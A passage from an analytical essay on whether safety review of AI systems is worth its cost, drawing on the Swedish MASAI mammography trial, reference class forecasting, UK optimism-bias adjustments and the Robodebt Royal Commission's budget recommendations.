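Swedish researchers have tested an AI system much more thoroughly than most companies do, and measured its returns in the process. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, a breast X-ray, and radiologists are in short supply. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a new arrangement in which an AI system scored each mammogram, sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

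The AI system had already been trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The trial then enrolled women at four Swedish sites from April 2021 to December 2022. After the first 80,033 women, the researchers checked that the AI was not missing cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 6.1 cancers were found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the result was good evidence that detection had not fallen.

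The table gives the later results.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

A false alarm means that doctors recalled a woman without cancer for further tests. Reading workload fell by 44%, or from two readings per mammogram to about 1.1 on average if each reading counts equally. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that the 12% fall in cancers between screenings was not statistically significant. The rise in the share of cancers that screening caught was significant.

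Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the next two years. Doctors would have found some of the others at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes.

This thorough testing took four years and nine months from the first enrolment to the full results in January 2026, partly because the researchers had to follow each woman for two years. At the trial's rates, a screening programme that examines 500,000 women a year would have found about 700 fewer cancers at screening for each year it waited for the results. That is a serious drawback of waiting, although nobody could have known its size without the trial.

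The programme did not have to wait that long, because the safety check published in 2023 had already shown similar detection with much less work, and half the women in the trial were benefiting from the AI throughout. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use such systems. Few companies could copy the full trial. IBM's respondents reported a useful life of 14 months for AI models, so a company that spent 57 months testing one would have replaced it about four times by the end. Companies could more easily copy the early check on a limited number of sites.

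Running an AI system on new cases without using its results is a cheaper way to find faults that old records can't reveal. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how British researchers tested a Google system, which did well on 115,973 past mammograms. They then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the team had to reset the score at which the system flags a possible cancer. Larkfield's testers, who use old customer questions, could run the assistant on live chats for a few weeks without using its answers, and might find a similar fault.

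The Swedish trial succeeded in one country, with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. It measured reading time instead of money, and further research on cost-effectiveness is still to come. But it is a counterexample to the idea that a demanding review must use up the returns, since the same trial established safety and measured the time saved.

### Correcting a forecast by past results

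A company can also make review look less expensive by correcting the forecast with reference class forecasting before anyone relies on it. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) describes the steps. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects large enough to be informative but similar enough to be comparable, works out the distribution of their results, and decides where the new project belongs in it.

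Pellworth's business case forecast savings of $1 million a month, or $12 million a year. Suppose its finance team finds ten earlier automation projects, some at other insurers, for which somebody kept both the business case and the measured savings. Dividing actual savings by forecast savings gives:

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85, 1.00, 1.30

The ten projects achieved an average of 0.60 of their forecast, with a median of 0.55, and eight achieved at least 0.35. Correcting a forecast by each of these figures gives a different apparent cost for a three-month review. The review is worth $2.4 million.

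| Figure used | Forecast per year | Apparent cost of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Original business case | $12.0 million | $3.2 million |
| Average | $7.2 million | $2.0 million |
| Median | $6.6 million | $1.85 million |
| Level that eight in ten reached | $4.2 million | $1.25 million |

With any of the corrections, the manager keeps the review. The average suits the decision to fund the project, because a company with many projects gains or loses the total across them. The lowest figure suits the budget, where only a shortfall causes trouble. However, the manager may still cut the review short. If she decides month by month and uses the median, the second month of review costs about $617,000 and is worth $600,000, so she stops after one. The median is still almost twice the $3.6 million a year that the system will actually save.

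Few companies could find ten such projects, as Pellworth does in this example, and even ten are too few for a precise estimate. A 98% confidence interval for the true median runs from the second-lowest result to the second-highest, or from 0.20 to 1.00, so the corrected forecast could be anything from $2.4 million to the original $12 million.

Published studies don't fill the gap. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers on the method, and the comparisons they describe mostly involve buildings and transport. For IT they cite an average cost overrun of 73%, but Pellworth needs figures on benefits. The collection of 2,062 public investments does include benefits, but its projects are roads, dams and railways. HFS found that a third of companies' main AI programmes had met their business case, which gives one point on the distribution but not how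 far the others fell short.

AI also changes quickly enough to make a reference class misleading. A customer-service chatbot from 2023 is a poor guide to an agent that can now look up an account and issue a refund. Cantarelli and colleagues describe "uniqueness bias", in which people ignore the past because they think their own project is different, but with AI the project sometimes is different. The best a company can probably do is use a broad class of software projects, treat the correction to its forecast as rough, and replace it with results from its own pilot as soon as there are any.

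Research on construction gives some support for that order. A study of 420 finished building projects in Turkey found that reference class forecasting improved on ordinary cost estimates. Related work by the same researchers found that it was the most accurate method early in a project, but that simpler statistical methods did better once the design was complete. Another researcher found no clear reason to adopt it for transport projects in Iceland, because the existing forecasts were already good.

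Forecasters can also work around the correction. If Pellworth's finance team always multiplies savings by 0.55, a product manager who wants $12 million in the business case can write $21.8 million. Flyvbjerg expected the method to achieve little where political or financial interests are the main reason for bad forecasts. Daniel Kahneman disagreed, telling Park that it should also help against deliberate distortion if an independent body does the checking, because it relies directly on past results.

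### The Treasury's adjustments

Britain applies a version of this idea to public spending. A 2002 review for the UK Treasury of large public purchases over the previous 20 years found that officials had underestimated capital costs by 38% on average. From 2003 the government required an adjustment for optimism bias, based on how far similar projects had missed their estimates. The Treasury uses "optimism bias" to mean the measured gap between estimate and result, whatever the cause, so the term covers more than honest over-optimism.

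Suppose a department estimates that a road will cost £100 million, but similar roads have cost 38% more than estimated. The department asks for £138 million.

Park tested whether this worked by studying 107 large projects in Britain, which had adopted the method, and the United States, which had not. Britain's average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the change. Its chance of finishing a project within budget was also 12% above target, while the United States fell 17% short.

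The "before" figure is the weak part of the comparison. British departments had discarded their older records, so Park had to use the Treasury review's published average instead of examining the earlier projects. That review covered public purchases in general, whereas Park's data cover transport, and this difference could account for some of the improvement. The American comparison helps, although the two countries build and pay for roads differently.

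Raising the estimate reduces the overrun, but the road still costs £138 million. A forecast is meant to be accurate so that a finance department can plan around it. However, the larger budget may tempt people to spend it, an objection that Park takes seriously.

The main limitation for safety review is that Park's evidence covers only costs. This is because the Department for Transport has applied the adjustment only to costs, although Treasury rules also apply it to duration and benefits. Pellworth's review was at risk because of overestimated benefits, and nobody has shown that official adjustments make benefit forecasts more accurate, though the arithmetic would be the same. A standard percentage also cuts a forecast based on a careful pilot by the same proportion as one copied from a brochure, unless the rules allow evidence to reduce the correction.

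### Who decides, and what finance books

Larkfield's chief operating officer both judges the reviews and answers for the savings. Giving those jobs to different people would remove the conflict. The company could let the privacy officer and the head of testing refuse a launch on their own authority, and allow appeals only to board members who had not promised the savings to anyone.

One objection to keeping review is that a reviewer who loses nothing from delay has no reason to hurry. People will blame her if a faulty system gets through, but nobody will notice if a good one waits six months, so she will tend to ask for another test. In the hospital example, where a tool prevented two serious injuries a month, that delay would hurt patients. A company can limit the problem by agreeing on the length of review, based on the risk, when it approves the project, and by requiring reviewers to explain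 any extension in writing.

Separation can also fail if the reviewers' findings go nowhere, as when Cabinet never heard the welfare lawyers' objection to Robodebt.

Organisations can also state benefits as a range. Pellworth could use its ten past projects to estimate that the system will probably save between $2.4 million and $12 million a year, with a middle estimate of $6.6 million. The three-month review stops being worth its cost when savings reach $8.8 million a year, and only three of the ten projects did well enough to reach that level. A manager who sees the range can tell that the case for cancelling the review depends on the system doing unusually well.

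She doesn't strictly need the range to decide whether the review is worth its cost. The average, $7.2 million, is enough because the cost of delay rises in proportion to the benefit. In practice, a range helps by making it harder to copy a single high figure into the budget. That benefit may not last, because finance has to enter one number, and the top of the range could influence people who claim to ignore it, as the asking price influenced the estate agents.

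A stricter rule is to book savings only after measuring them. Larkfield would then cut its customer-service budget only once the pilot had produced a result, and a launch that slipped from September to December would not cause a shortfall. For Pellworth, this rule has a larger effect than any correction to the forecast, because the review pays for itself even at the original forecast of $12 million a year once nobody counts postponed savings as lost.

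Finance departments have a good reason to resist. A budget cut forces managers to turn saved time into saved money. Without one, the time tends to go to other work, as may have happened in the British government's Copilot trial. A compromise would be to set the date of the budget decision in advance and base the amount on the pilot's results.

Measurement can also mislead if it counts the wrong thing, as when Robodebt's false debts were counted as savings. Larkfield's pilot should count repeat calls, complaints and refunds as well, and run long enough for them to appear.

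### Sending the legal advice with the budget

Two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations address the point where the legal objection disappeared. Recommendation 15.1 would require every new policy proposal in the Australian budget to include a statement on whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful. This would be separate from any question about the law that authorises the spending. Recommendation 15.2 would require officials to attach any internal or external legal advice on whether a change is needed to every version of the budget submission that goes to other agencies or Cabinet ministers.

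The statement alone would have changed little in 2015, because the Cabinet proposal already said that no legislation was necessary. The attachment might have changed a great deal, because ministers would have received the lawyers' 2014 advice and could have asked why the proposal disagreed with it. Recommendation 15.3 also calls for a statement of whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal office, has reviewed the advice and agrees with it.

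The Commission also made recommendations about the forecast (15.5 and 15.6). The two welfare agencies would document the basis for the savings they expect from compliance measures, including their data sources, and give this to the finance department so it could test the assumptions. An official there might then have asked how much money was left in the mismatches that staff had not already examined.

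The weakness of recommendation 15.2 is that it covers only advice that exists. Officials who know that a lawyer's doubts will reach Cabinet may avoid asking for written advice, or may leave it in draft. The Commission tried to close part of this gap with recommendations 19.5 and 19.6, under which agencies must either finalise a draft within three months or record why they did not. Neither recommendation can make officials ask for advice. Requiring fresh advice on every proposal would, but it would also add many proposals that raise no legal doubt to the lawyers' queue, and slow queues are one reason people are tempted to avoid review.

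A company could adopt the same practice by attaching its reviewers' comments to the business case. At Larkfield, the investment committee would have read the privacy officer's concerns about billing records before it approved the $4.8 million. Her comments would have been tentative, because she would have had only a brochure to review and no assistant to test. A committee might also take a short list of early concerns as a sign that the full review could be short.
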